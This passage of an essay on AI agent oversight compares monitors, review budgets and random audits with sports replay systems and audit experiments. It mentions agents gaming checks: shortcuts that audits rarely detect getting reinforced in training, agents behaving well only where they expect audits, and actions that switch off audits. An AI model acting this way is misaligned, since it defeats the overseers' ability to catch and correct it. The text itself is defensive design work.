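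VAR also takes time, and supporters seem to mind this more than the errors. League officials put the average VAR delay at 37 seconds for the current season, 38 for the last and 28 for the one before, according to Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026). In the trust's summer survey, 95% of supporters were unhappy with how long decisions took and 67% with their accuracy. The trust suspects a few very long reviews cause most of the annoyance, and it asked the league to publish the share that last over a minute. An operator whose agents wait for review should also track the longest waits, since an average can hide them.

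### Coaches as the trigger in the same sport

Football Video Support (FVS) seems an ideal comparison, because the sport and most of the reviewable incidents are the same, but coaches choose what to review. FIFA's *Football Video Support Protocol* does not let a coach withdraw a request card after handing it over.

Published results are still limited. FIFA's *Football Video Support moving forwards and gaining global momentum* (2025) calls the first results encouraging but gives no totals for requests or overturns. At the 2025 men's Under-20 World Cup in Chile, Morocco became the first team to use a card. It contested a penalty, and the referee reversed the decision (Morocco World News, 2025). *"Simplified version" of VAR emerging as vital at Under-20 World Cup* (Associated Press, in Lethbridge Herald, 2025) describes coaches' requests as crucial in several group matches. We can't calculate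 an overturn rate or count missed errors from these anecdotes.

The ball was in play for 50 minutes 43 seconds per match at the 2025 Under-17 World Cup, which used FVS. That was about five minutes less than in 2023. This is the one figure on time, and it is hard to interpret. FIFA Training Centre's *FIFA U-17 World Cup 2025* lists FVS as one possible reason for the drop, along with injuries, long throw-ins and slower goal kicks.

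Even with complete totals, we could not tell whether coaches or VARs are better at choosing what to review. FVS matches have fewer cameras, so more original decisions will stand however well the coaches choose, which could lower the overturn rate. Referees in lower divisions may also make more errors, which could raise the rate by giving coaches more wrong decisions to challenge.

A better test would keep the cameras and referees the same. Coaches in a league with VAR could record which decisions they would have contested, with no effect on the match, and an independent panel could judge all the incidents. The 20 errors that VAR missed in 2025–26 came in 20 different matches, so two requests per team would have been enough to contest them all. The test would measure how many such errors coaches notice and how many correct decisions they would also contest.

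It would not show how many errors those requests would have corrected, because the referee would still have to change the decision after seeing the replay. Football's authorities are interested, though. IFAB has begun a two-year review of VAR, and STV News quotes Mark Bullingham, chief executive of the English Football Association, asking what lessons the FVS trial offers for VAR. France's third division adopted FVS in August 2026, according to Madata.GR's *Γαλλία* (2026), so there will soon be more matches to study.

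### Ranking an agent's work for review

In the equivalent arrangement for AI, a monitor that uses little compute scores each item of an agent's work, and a reviewer checks the items from the highest score down until time runs out. VAR instead reviews every incident that passes its threshold. On a day with more errors than usual, a threshold leads to more reviews, whereas a ranking keeps the workload fixed and leaves more errors unreviewed.

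The obvious score is the estimated chance that an item is wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a different one:

review value = r × c × h / q

Here r is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could repair it, h is the impact of the error and q is the cost of the review. The value of c is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures whether the evidence shows what needs correcting, and the other whether there is a single clear correction.

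Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of containing a wrong figure that the reviewer could correct from a table. If its repairability and impact are both 1, it scores 0.50. Another answer has a 90% chance of overstating a finding. Its impact is 2, but its repairability is only 0.09, so it scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2, or about 0.16. The overseer therefore sends the first answer to review before the second, even though the second is more likely to be wrong.

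Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about company accounts and scientific claims. They planted errors of five types in half of the answers. They set repairability and impact by hand for each type, and gave every review the same cost. The reviewer could check 20% of the answers, or 144.

| | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Errors left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 80.0% | 91.1% |
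| Ranked by chance of being wrong | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Ranked by review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The two rankings left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed because neither could have done much better. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 216, or 60%, had to go unreviewed. Nearly every answer reviewed under either ranking was wrong, but about 43 of the errors reviewed under the first ranking were repairable, compared with 102 under the ranking by review value.

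This improvement is partly built into the test. No human reviewer took part, and a reviewed error counted as repaired only if a fixed rule could recover the right answer from the evidence. The rule could do this for every altered figure and every reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell", but not for any overstated scope or wrong conclusion. The ranking therefore favoured the types of error that the test counted as repairable. When the researchers raised both components of repairability by 0.2 for every type, the advantage disappeared and 88.8% of errors went unrepaired.

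| Planted error | Repairability (c) | Impact (h) | c × h | Left unreviewed when ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figure | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

The new ranking left every answer with an overstated scope unreviewed. Even an answer certain to have this error would score only 0.18, less than one with a 19% chance of containing an altered figure. Reviewers repaired more errors but saw fewer of the serious ones, and the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by impact, rose from 54.9% to 66.8%.

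That trade-off is often wrong for an agent's actions. Park and colleagues gave no credit for withholding an answer that the reviewer could not correct. But a reviewer who sees an agent about to pay the wrong supplier can stop the payment without knowing who the right supplier is. Nearly every error is "repairable" in this way before the action takes effect, so c matters little. Whether anyone could undo the action later matters more, so the operator should count irreversibility as part of the impact. A deleted file with a backup can wait for a later check, but an irreversible payment can't.

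Rating an error's impact by its type is also crude, because the same mistake can matter a lot in one situation and hardly at all in another. Liverpool won 4–2 despite a missed red card for an opponent, while Arsenal benefited from VAR errors in three matches it won 1–0. The Miami Herald's *2025–26 Premier League Table Without Every Official VAR Error* estimates that VAR errors gained Arsenal four points, assuming every missed penalty would have produced a goal.

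Ranking reviews by value per minute can fail when reviews take different amounts of time, and it is harder when actions arrive one by one. Suppose a reviewer has an hour left. One review takes 10 minutes and is worth 10, and another takes 60 minutes and is worth 54. The first is worth more per minute, but starting with it leaves too little time for the second, so following the ranking gains 10 instead of 54. Park and colleagues note that finding the best set of reviews exactly is a knapsack problem, the standard mathematical problem of packing the most value into a limited space. They also ranked a finished batch, but an agent's next action may be about to take effect. The operator can't wait until the end of the day to see where it ranks, so has to set a cut-off in advance, much as a player does with the break-even rule.

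### A monitor in use

Cursor, an AI coding tool, has a monitor of this kind called Auto-review. The only figures on it come from the vendor's own account, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak). Sandboxes, which limit what a command can affect, and lists of permitted commands already cover many of the agent's actions. A small language model judges the rest before they run. It can open files to see what a command would do, and it is stricter when the possible damage is greater.

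The monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks an action, it sends its reasons to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user. About 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, according to Gomes and McPeak.

Those figures show how rarely the system interrupts people, which matters because users who see too many requests stop reading them. They do not measure its accuracy, since a monitor that blocked 4% of actions at random would match the first figure. The company tested the monitor on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' work, and on invented cases of serious harm, but the account does not report how often it missed harmful actions or raised false alarms.

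### False alarms when errors are rare

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, T the share of wrong actions that the monitor flags, and F the share of correct actions that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that point to a real error is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose an agent performs 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer has time for 96 reviews. A monitor flags 90% of wrong actions and 5% of correct ones.

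| Share of actions that are wrong | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| 1% | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 99.9 | 1.8% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but in the last one the reviewer would spend an eight-hour day checking 96 of about 102 flags and find 1.7 errors on average. That is nearly five hours of work per error, which is worthwhile if the error would have wiped a customer database but not if it would have misaligned a table. A reviewer who sees dozens of consecutive false alarms may also stop looking carefully. For half the flags to be real errors, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

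Park and colleagues' data show the same effect. When they reduced the share of wrong answers to 5% and still allowed review of 20% of answers, four reviews were available for every error. Both rankings still missed about 16% of the errors, and almost four in five reviews went to correct answers. The same effect could apply to Cursor's 4% block rate. If one in 1,000 of the actions its monitor judges were harmful, and the monitor caught every one, 39 of every 40 blocks would be false alarms.

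VAR avoids this problem. In 2025–26, referees accepted its advice 105 times and rejected it four times. Three of the accepted changes were wrong, and the panel did not fault two of the rejections, so about 95% of VAR's interventions were sound. VAR checks only a few kinds of incident, and in the international study about one in 13 of the initial decisions it checked was wrong. It also intervenes only when an error is clear, so it leaves some real errors uncorrected.

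An operator can narrow the monitor's work in a similar way by exempting actions that can do little harm, such as reading a public web page. Exempt actions get no check, so the operator should choose them carefully. In 2025–26, VAR could not review second cautions, and the panel found 12 errors involving them. Nine players should have received a second caution but did not, and three received one wrongly.

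### Errors the monitor shares with the agent

A monitor may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch, just as an agent may when it challenges another built on the same model. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 90% of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all 100, it misses 10. But if 30 come from a misreading that the monitor shares, it misses those 30 and 7 of the other 70, for a total of 37.

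The monitor could still catch 90% of planted errors, because the person who invented them did not share the misreading. Both Park and colleagues' test and Cursor's invented cases have this limitation. An operator would get a better estimate from real agent errors that someone found by other means, such as a customer's complaint or a failure weeks later.

Football may have a similar problem. VARs are current or former referees, with much the same training as the referee on the pitch. Five of the 20 interventions that VAR missed in 2025–26 involved defenders holding opponents in the penalty area. Neither the referee nor the VAR punished the holding, but a panel made up mostly of former players and coaches thought they should have. The officials may have seen it and applied a shared, lenient standard, in which case better cameras would not have helped. The Newcastle United Supporters Trust says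 the league has told referees to be stricter about holding this season. Some of the trust's members want people other than referees to act as VARs.

Besides using a different model for the monitor, an operator can give it different evidence. A monitor that reads only the agent's explanation of a deletion may accept the agent's false assumption about who owns the files, while one that checks the file records could find the mistake.

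### Who sets the score

When affected parties can ask for review, many people share the choice of what to review, whereas a ranking gives that choice to whoever sets the score. Park and colleagues' values for repairability and impact left one type of error entirely unreviewed, even though each value looks reasonable by itself. A company could do the same by assigning a high impact to errors that lose it money and a low one to errors that lose its customers money. The customers' cases would then never reach the top of the list, and nobody would have to hide or reject a complaint.

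Premier League clubs created the panel in 2022 partly so that someone other than the referees' organisation would measure performance. That organisation still has a role, since it agrees the list of incidents with the league and has one of the five votes. But the league now publishes the results every week, so clubs and supporters can dispute particular verdicts. The maker of an AI agent often also builds its monitor, chooses the threshold and decides which figures to publish, as Cursor does. An outside body could instead set the impact values, or at least see them and the types of action that never reach a reviewer. Customers could also keep the right to request a review, however low the monitor has scored their case.

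## Review at random

Users, agents and monitors send an action to review because something about it looks wrong, but a random audit can select any action. Operators can use random audits to measure the errors that every other trigger misses, and to deter deliberate ones. Audits can't deter an honest agent's mistakes, but its operator still needs to know how often it makes them.

### Estimating the errors nobody reported

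Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a day. Users and a monitor send 96 of them to review, and the reviewer finds 24 errors. The agent's overall error rate was 1.2% if the other 1,904 actions were all correct, and 96.4% if they were all wrong. The higher figure is implausible, but the review records can't rule it out. The 25% error rate among the reviewed actions is no use as an estimate either, because users and the monitor picked those actions for looking wrong. This is selection bias, and another year of reviews chosen the same way would not remove it.

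Suppose the operator also draws 100 of the unreviewed actions at random, and the reviewer finds five errors. The best estimate is that 5% of the 1,904 unreviewed actions were wrong, or about 95. That would mean the agent made about 119 errors that day and the other triggers caught only a fifth of them. The estimate is rough because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among unreviewed actions runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, or about 31 to 215 errors. Even at the low end, the other triggers missed more errors than they caught.

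Random audits often find no errors, but that result still gives some information about the error rate. If a share p of the actions is wrong, n random audits all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean audits is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An operator who sees 300 clean audits can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n clean audits, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

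| Random audits, all clean | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Reviewer's time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

Thirty clean audits don't prove that an agent is reliable, because an agent that gets one action in eleven wrong would pass all thirty about 6% of the time.

The limit depends on the number of audits and barely on the number of actions. An operator learns about as much from 300 audits a month whether its agents take ten thousand actions or ten million, so a large operator can measure its agents for a much smaller share of its costs than a small one can.

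The table's figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer spots only 60% of them, 300 clean audits put the rate below 1.7%, not 1%. The figures also require the audited actions to be independent of one another. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start of a task may repeat the mistake at every step, so 300 steps from three tasks provide much less evidence about the error rate than one step from each of 300 tasks. Finally, the reviewer has to check every action in the sample. If the reviewer skips 10 of the 300 because they are too complicated to check, the sample's true error rate could be as high as 3.3% even if the other 290 are all correct.

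### Sampling risky actions more often

If every action has the same chance of being audited, most audits will fall on trivial actions, because most actions are trivial. The operator can sample risky actions more heavily and still get an unbiased estimate, provided it records each action's chance of selection and weights the audited actions to match. An audited action that had a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 actions, and one that had a 1-in-5 chance counts as five.

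Suppose an agent takes 9,000 low-risk actions and 1,000 high-risk ones. The operator audits 1% of the first group and 20% of the second.

| | Actions | Chance of audit | Audits | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 2 | 2 / 0.01 = 200 |
| High-risk | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 10 | 10 / 0.20 = 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 290 | 12 | 250 |

The weighted estimate is 250 errors in 10,000 actions, or 2.5%, whereas dividing 12 errors by 290 audits would give 4.1%. Sampling high-risk actions more heavily makes the estimate for low-risk actions less precise, since one more error found among them would add 100 to the estimate. That is usually a good trade because the operator cares more about high-risk actions. To estimate total harm, the operator can divide the damage from each error found by its chance of selection and add up the results.

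Each action's chance of review can depend on a monitor's score, as long as no action's chance is zero. Weighting the sample can't correct for actions that could never be selected, because nothing in the sample represents them.

### When the chance of an audit deters

Suppose an agent can gain G by breaking a rule. The operator audits a share a of such actions, an audit recognises the violation with probability d, and an agent that is caught loses P, which includes any gain it has to give back. Breaking the rule is worth G − a × d × P on average. It stops being worthwhile when

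a × d × P ≥ G.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same payoff for people or firms that make false claims for benefits or credit, except that its audits always expose a lie. One of its example penalties is from Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll must pay the toll and a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, a driver who evades a $5 toll saves $5 but must pay $105 if caught, so checking 4.8% of drivers is enough to deter evasion. If the check recognises only half the evaders, it has to cover 9.5% of drivers.

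Detection matters as much as the audit rate. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, an operator whose reviewers recognise half of all violations must audit 20% of actions to deter violations. If reviewers recognise only one violation in ten, the operator must audit every action, and if they recognise fewer, no audit rate is high enough.

The audit rate must also rise with the gain from a shortcut. Suppose one kind of shortcut is worth 1 and another is worth 4, audits always detect both, and the penalty for each is 20. Deterring them requires audit rates of 5% and 20%. If the two opportunities are equally common, auditing 12.5% of both takes the same amount of work, but the larger shortcut is now worth taking because its expected penalty is only 2.5. Das and colleagues show that everyone who cheats in their model picks a report with the highest payoff after penalties, so extra auditing of other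 reports does not stop them.

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1979, when Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* described two parties, only one of which knows how much money it has. The other can find out only through a costly audit. If audits must follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower pays a set amount, and the lender audits only if the borrower reports that it can't pay.

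Townsend then showed that auditing those bad reports at random can be better than auditing all of them. Suppose a project returns either 100 or 40, and the borrower owes 60 after a good result and 20 after a bad one. A borrower with 100 keeps 40 by telling the truth and 80 by pretending to have only 40. If an audit exposes the lie, the lender takes everything. Auditing half of the bad reports is enough to remove the gain from lying, because a liar then keeps 80 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 40, the same as telling the truth. The lender does half as many audits as it would if it audited every bad report.

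Later theorists found that, under very general conditions, the best scheme audits some reports at random and also rewards people whom an audit finds truthful. If everyone who passes an audit receives R, anyone caught incurs the penalty and also misses the reward, so the condition becomes a × d × (P + R) ≥ G. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and detection of one half, a reward of 10 halves the necessary audit rate from 20% to 10%.

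Unlike a borrower, who gains by reporting bad news, an agent rewarded for finishing its work gains by reporting good news. An operator looking for deception should therefore draw its audits mainly from tasks the agent calls complete. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies people who all want as large an allowance as possible, when the auditor can check only a few of them. It similarly finds that the best scheme randomly audits those whose reports are above a cutoff.

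### What an AI agent has to lose

Fines and dismissal work on people because people care what happens to them next. For an AI agent, the clearest equivalent is a lower score during training, which makes similar behaviour less likely. The agent need not fear anything or even know about the audits. If a shortcut adds one point and an audit that recognises it deducts ten, the average gain from the shortcut is 1 − 10 × a × d, where a is the chance of an audit and d is the chance that the audit recognises the shortcut. Training discourages the shortcut only when that figure is below zero.

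But d differs between shortcuts. Suppose the operator audits 40% of training tasks, and reviewers recognise edited tests half the time but a subtler trick only 5% of the time. Editing a test then scores −1 on average, and the trick scores +0.8. Training would suppress test editing and reinforce the trick, and audits would catch fewer shortcuts as the agent switched to it.

After training, an operator that catches an agent doing something wrong can undo the work, reduce the agent's permissions or stop using it. These steps limit the damage, but they deter only an agent whose choices depend on what will happen to it later, which may not be true of one that starts each task with no memory of the last. The operator gets more from a failed audit by looking for the same error elsewhere and correcting its cause. The company that built or runs the agent is easier to deter, because its people can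 foresee a fine or a lost contract and act to avoid it.

Deterrence also fails against honest mistakes, which a larger penalty does not prevent. It fails too when an agent can tell which actions will be audited, because the agent can behave well on those alone. The operator should therefore choose which actions to audit after they happen, or at least keep the selection where the agent cannot read it. Random audits are also much better at catching habits than single acts. If the operator audits 2% of actions and recognises every violation, it has an 87% chance of catching an agent at least once if the agent takes a shortcut 100 times, but only a 2% chance of catching a single violation, however serious.

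The hardest case is an action that would let the agent switch off the audits or escape correction altogether. The agent then gains the most and faces no penalty, so the formula doesn't help. Such actions need review before they take effect.

### Baseball parks with and without cameras

Sport offers little direct evidence, because it hardly ever reviews decisions at random during play. The nearest case is QuesTec, a camera system that Major League Baseball once used to grade umpires' ball and strike calls, though not to change them during the game. From 2004 to 2008 only about a third of parks had it, according to a news release from Southern Methodist University. Umpires knew it was the main tool for judging them, and the league considered an umpire substandard if more than 10% of his calls differed from the system's.

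*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) looked for racial bias by comparing the same umpires' calls in parks with and without QuesTec cameras. In parks without them, minority pitchers were 0.63 percentage points more likely to get a called strike from an umpire of their own race or ethnicity than from another umpire. For white pitchers the difference was 0.25 points. The favouritism appeared at the edges of the strike zone, where umpires have the most discretion, and disappeared when a large crowd was watching an important pitch.

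That looks like deterrence, but in the monitored parks the bias reversed instead of disappearing. It ran against pitchers with a matching umpire, by 1.03 points for minority pitchers and 0.33 points for white ones. Umpires who knew they were being graded might have overcorrected, or part of the pattern might be noise.

In *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012) found little evidence of bias in data from 1997 to 2008, or of any change in it under QuesTec. Their disagreement with the earlier finding that monitoring reduced bias came mostly from one statistical choice. If the model gives each pitcher a single baseline rate of called strikes, the cameras have no significant effect on bias. If it gives each pitcher separate baselines for monitored and unmonitored parks, the effect appears. Some of the comparisons also rest on very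 few pitches. From 2004 to 2008, Black umpires judged only about 2,550 pitches from Black pitchers. The QuesTec result is too fragile to count as strong evidence that monitoring removes bias.

There is better evidence that umpires became more accurate. Mills (2017), in *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation*, found improvements across the league that coincided with new monitoring technology and with later changes in training and feedback. Younger umpires gained more from the training and feedback. Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of homeplate umpire calls*, studied about three million calls by 121 umpires and also found that skill improved, although several biases persisted. Umpires may have improved because they learned where they had been wrong rather than because they feared a bad grade. An operator who wants the same benefit would have to feed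 audit results back into an agent's training or instructions.

QuesTec also differed from a random audit in that it graded every call in certain parks, and umpires knew which ones. The cameras may have changed how umpires behaved in those parks, but they gave umpires no reason to behave the same way elsewhere.

### Audits of village roads and tax returns

Outside sport, researchers have randomly raised the chance of an audit and measured how people responded. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen districts, village officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that auditors would read the results aloud at a village meeting.

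To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and work out how much sand, rock and gravel had gone into them. They also surveyed local prices and wages, and compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Olken had four short test roads built to learn how much material normally goes missing without any theft.

In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the money for the roads' main items was unaccounted for, compared with 19.2% in the audited villages. Estimates of the difference range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical model, and Olken settles on about eight. Villages audited during construction did no better than those only threatened with a later audit, so the threat seems to have caused the reduction. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that the savings more than justified the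 cost of the audits.

Olken also tested review by the people affected. In some villages the project handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but overall losses barely changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers know whether they have been paid. They had no effect on missing materials. Materials made up about three-quarters of the spending, and no single villager had much reason to count them. The comment forms helped only when schools, rather than the village government, distributed them. Similarly, an AI agent's users will notice a missing refund sooner than a missing safety check.

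Even when villages were sure to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Audits could not be made more likely, so the weakness must have been in detection or the penalty. Auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which would not prove theft in court, and prosecutions were rare. Olken's estimates suggest that losses fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

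Some of the corruption may also have shifted to nepotism, which the auditors did not check. Project officials in audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives. An agent under audit could likewise shift to misconduct that the reviewer's checklist leaves out.

The experiment compared a 4% chance of review with certain review, so it doesn't show the effect of raising the chance from 4% to 10%, which is closer to the choice most operators of AI agents face.

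*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that used random audits both to measure tax evasion and to deter it. The tax authority selected more than 40,000 taxpayers and thoroughly audited a random half. The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed the income reported by third parties.

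An operator can copy that arrangement. When a bank confirms a payment or a separate system records a test result, the agent can't easily misreport it, and auditors can focus on statements that no other source confirms.

### Whether random review wastes attention

The obvious objection to random review is that it nearly always checks work with nothing wrong. In the previous section's example, an agent made two errors in 2,000 actions a day, and a reviewer who checked 96 of the monitor's flags each day found about 1.7 of them. Checking 96 random actions a day would find about one error every ten days, or about 18 times fewer.

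But the example simply assumes the operator knows that the monitor catches 90% of errors. Suppose the operator moves 300 reviews from flagged actions to unflagged ones, which leaves about five more errors uncorrected. If the monitor is as good as the operator believes, these audits will almost certainly find nothing, and the operator will learn that the error rate among unflagged actions is below 1%. If the monitor misses the same kinds of errors that the agent makes, and 2% of unflagged actions are wrong, the audits will find about six errors, and the chance that they find none is about 1 in 400. Reviewing flagged actions would not have exposed that problem, however many the operator reviewed. How many reviews to set aside for audits depends on what else those reviews could do, which a later section discusses.

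Successful deterrence creates a different temptation to cut the audits, because after months of clean results a manager may reasonably wonder whether reviewers are needed. But an agent or company that expects the audits to stop has no reason to behave as if they will continue. Townsend's random scheme avoids this problem by assuming a device, such as an urn, that both sides know will trigger audits at the agreed rate. An operator could approximate this by fixing the rate in advance and letting an outside party check that the draws took place.

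The objection is strongest for errors that are very rare and very harmful. If one action in 10,000 wipes a database, an operator would need about 30,000 clean audits to show that the rate had fallen, and at the original rate that many actions would include about three wipes. Usually, though, only a small and recognisable group of commands can do such damage. If 50 of a day's 2,000 actions use these commands, a reviewer with time for 96 reviews can check all 50 before they run and have 46 reviews left.

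## How many reviews to allow, and what a wasted one should cost

A review budget limits the number of requests and sets rules for using them: whether a successful request counts against the limit, what the penalty is for a failed one, when unused requests expire, and who may make them. Sports leagues have changed these rules often enough to show some of their effects, and we can predict others with simple arithmetic.

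### The number

In the earlier worked example, a user watches an agent take ten steps, one in five of them doubtful, and can expect one wrong action. If users keep their review after a successful request, allowing one review corrects 0.75 errors on average and allowing two corrects 0.94. More reviews could add at most 0.06. Over twenty steps, the user can expect two errors, and allowing a second review corrects another 0.45 on average, compared with 0.19 over ten steps. An operator should therefore allow more reviews for longer tasks, up to the point where users seldom run out.

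A higher cap on challenges would change little in the NFL. Coaches challenged 151 plays in 2025, the most since 2019, according to NBC Sports' *NFL tweaks rules to allow coach’s designee to initiate replay challenges*. With 32 teams playing 17 games each, that is about one challenge per team every three or four games, although each team could make at least two in every game. The penalty for a failed challenge is the main deterrent, and the league also reviews many of the most important plays without being asked.

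### The refund

Without a refund, the user in the example should ask only when q, the chance of an overturn, is higher than L, the option value. Asking gains q − L, which averages (1 − L)²/2 over all values of q. One step in five is doubtful, and with a single review L is simply V(t − 1), so

V(t) = V(t − 1) + 0.1(1 − V(t − 1))².

After ten steps this comes to 0.52, compared to 0.75 with the refund. The table gives averages over ten steps. Its last column is the break-even probability when ten steps remain.

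| Budget | Errors corrected | Reviews used | Most reviews possible | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, no refund | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1 | 52% |
| One review, refund | 0.75 | 1.20 | 10 | 43% |
| Two reviews, no refund | 0.80 | 1.37 | 2 | 28% |
| Two reviews, refund | 0.94 | 1.72 | 10 | 16% |

A single refundable review corrects nearly as many errors as two non-refundable ones and takes less of the reviewer's time on average. But nobody knows in advance how much time it will take. If the agent goes wrong at every step, the user can keep asking and winning, and the reviewer may have to do ten reviews. Review is most useful in that case, but a reviewer has to be available to do it.

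The NFL limits that exposure by letting a coach earn a third challenge but never a fourth, according to the *Official Playing Rules of the National Football League* (2026). Until 2024, a coach had to win both of the first two challenges to earn the third, according to Pro Football Network's *What Are the NFL’s Challenge Rules?*

Cricket's rule is more generous because it also refunds leg-before-wicket reviews that prove too close to overturn. By Davis's count, about a third of leg-before-wicket reviews, or a quarter of all reviews, were too close to overturn in the years after 2012. An operator could similarly refund failed requests that reviewers mark as reasonable. Users with honest doubts would then risk less by requesting a review.

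### A price for failed requests

Some leagues take away more than the request itself. An extra price F for a failed request works like the embarrassment of being wrong and raises the break-even probability to

(L + F) / (G + L + F),

where G is the gain from a reversal. If G is 3 and L is 1, a price of 2 raises the threshold from 25% to 50%. A higher price should make requests rarer and more successful.

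In the NFL, a team that loses a challenge also loses a timeout, one of the few breaks it may call in each half. A coach must have a timeout left to challenge, and challenging without one brings a 15-yard penalty.

NFL coaches won about 47% of their challenges in 2017, according to Football Zebras (2018). TSN's *Why NFL replay reviews are succeeding at unprecedented rates* puts the rate at 40% in 2024 and 60% over the first seven weeks of 2025. The penalty for a failed challenge had not changed, but the league had started showing coaches the same camera feed its replay officials use, instead of only the television broadcast. Coaches also challenged more often, 60 times in those seven weeks compared with an average of 51.5 in the previous four seasons. Better information should increase both the number of challenges and their success rate, but a higher penalty should not. Sixty challenges is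 a small sample, but the improvement is large. An operator who wants better review requests might start by showing users more of what the agent did.

Ice hockey provides the best test of penalties for failed challenges. From 2015, coaches in the National Hockey League (NHL) could ask for video review of a goal, but they lost their only timeout if the request failed. For 2017–18, the league changed the penalty for a failed offside challenge from a lost timeout to a minor penalty, as NBC Sports' *NHL teams will receive penalties for failed offside challenges* (2017) reported. The team then plays a man short for two minutes. Teams still lost their timeout for a failed goaltender interference challenge.

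Winging It In Motown's *How successful is your coach with the coach's challenge* compared offside and interference challenges before and after the penalty. Offside challenges fell from 126 to 71, and their success rate rose from 32% to 56%. Interference challenges rose from 160 to 188. About 41 offside challenges succeeded before the penalty and about 40 after, so the penalty seems to have deterred almost only challenges that would have failed. Coaches also had two years of practice by then, which may account for part of the improvement.

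In 2019–20 the league extended the penalty to every kind of challenge. The NHL reports that this time both challenges and overturned goals fell steeply. Schram (2023) counted 337 challenges in 2016–17 and 225 in 2022–23, when there were more games. The result probably differed because offside is a question of fact, which a team's video staff can settle before the coach challenges, while interference is a matter of judgement. In 2023–24 coaches won 86% of offside challenges but only 54% of interference challenges, according to Scouting the Refs' *Coach's Challenges for 2023-24 Regular Season* (2024). In 2025–26, up to the Olympic break, The Hockey News counted 24 successes in 67 interference challenges, or 36%. A penalty filters out bad requests only if people can tell which ones are bad, and otherwise it discourages good ones too.

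Hockey coaches may also overreact to the two-minute penalty for a failed challenge. If the opponent scores during one such penalty in five, a failed challenge gives up an average of 0.2 goals, while a successful one saves a goal. A challenge is then worth making if its chance of success is above 0.2/1.2, or 17%, and both kinds of challenge succeed much more often than that.

An operator can work out a sensible price. Suppose that every review takes time worth c, that requests are unlimited and that only failures pay. The operator wants people to ask when qG is greater than c, which means when q is above c/G. A price F makes them ask when q is above F/(G + F). The two thresholds match when

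F = cG / (G − c).

If a review takes five minutes and the error would waste 20, the right penalty for a failed request is 6.7 minutes. The penalty is longer than the review because people whose requests succeed are not penalized.

A penalty for a wasted review suits a software agent better than human users, who may already ask for reviews too rarely. A monetary fee would also deter poorer customers most.

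### Requests made to gain time

People may ask for a review because they want the pause. Before the NHL adopted challenges, Bleacher Report's *Detailing how NHL coaching challenges would work* warned that a coach who had already used the team's timeout might make a baseless challenge to rest the players, and proposed a penalty to prevent it. When the only penalty for a failed challenge is a lost timeout, a coach who was about to call a timeout anyway loses nothing extra by challenging, and the call might be changed.

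We don't know how common this is, because records of challenges show outcomes and not motives, although honest misperception could explain most challenges in tennis. According to theScore's *NFL to allow coaches to delegate replay challenge duties*, some NFL coaches admit that they also throw the flag out of emotion.

The temptation could be greater with AI agents, because a review may hold up an action for hours. Suppose an agent is about to collect a debt and the debtor can ask for a review first. If the delay is worth D to the debtor whatever the outcome, the break-even probability falls to

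(L + F − D) / (G + L + F).

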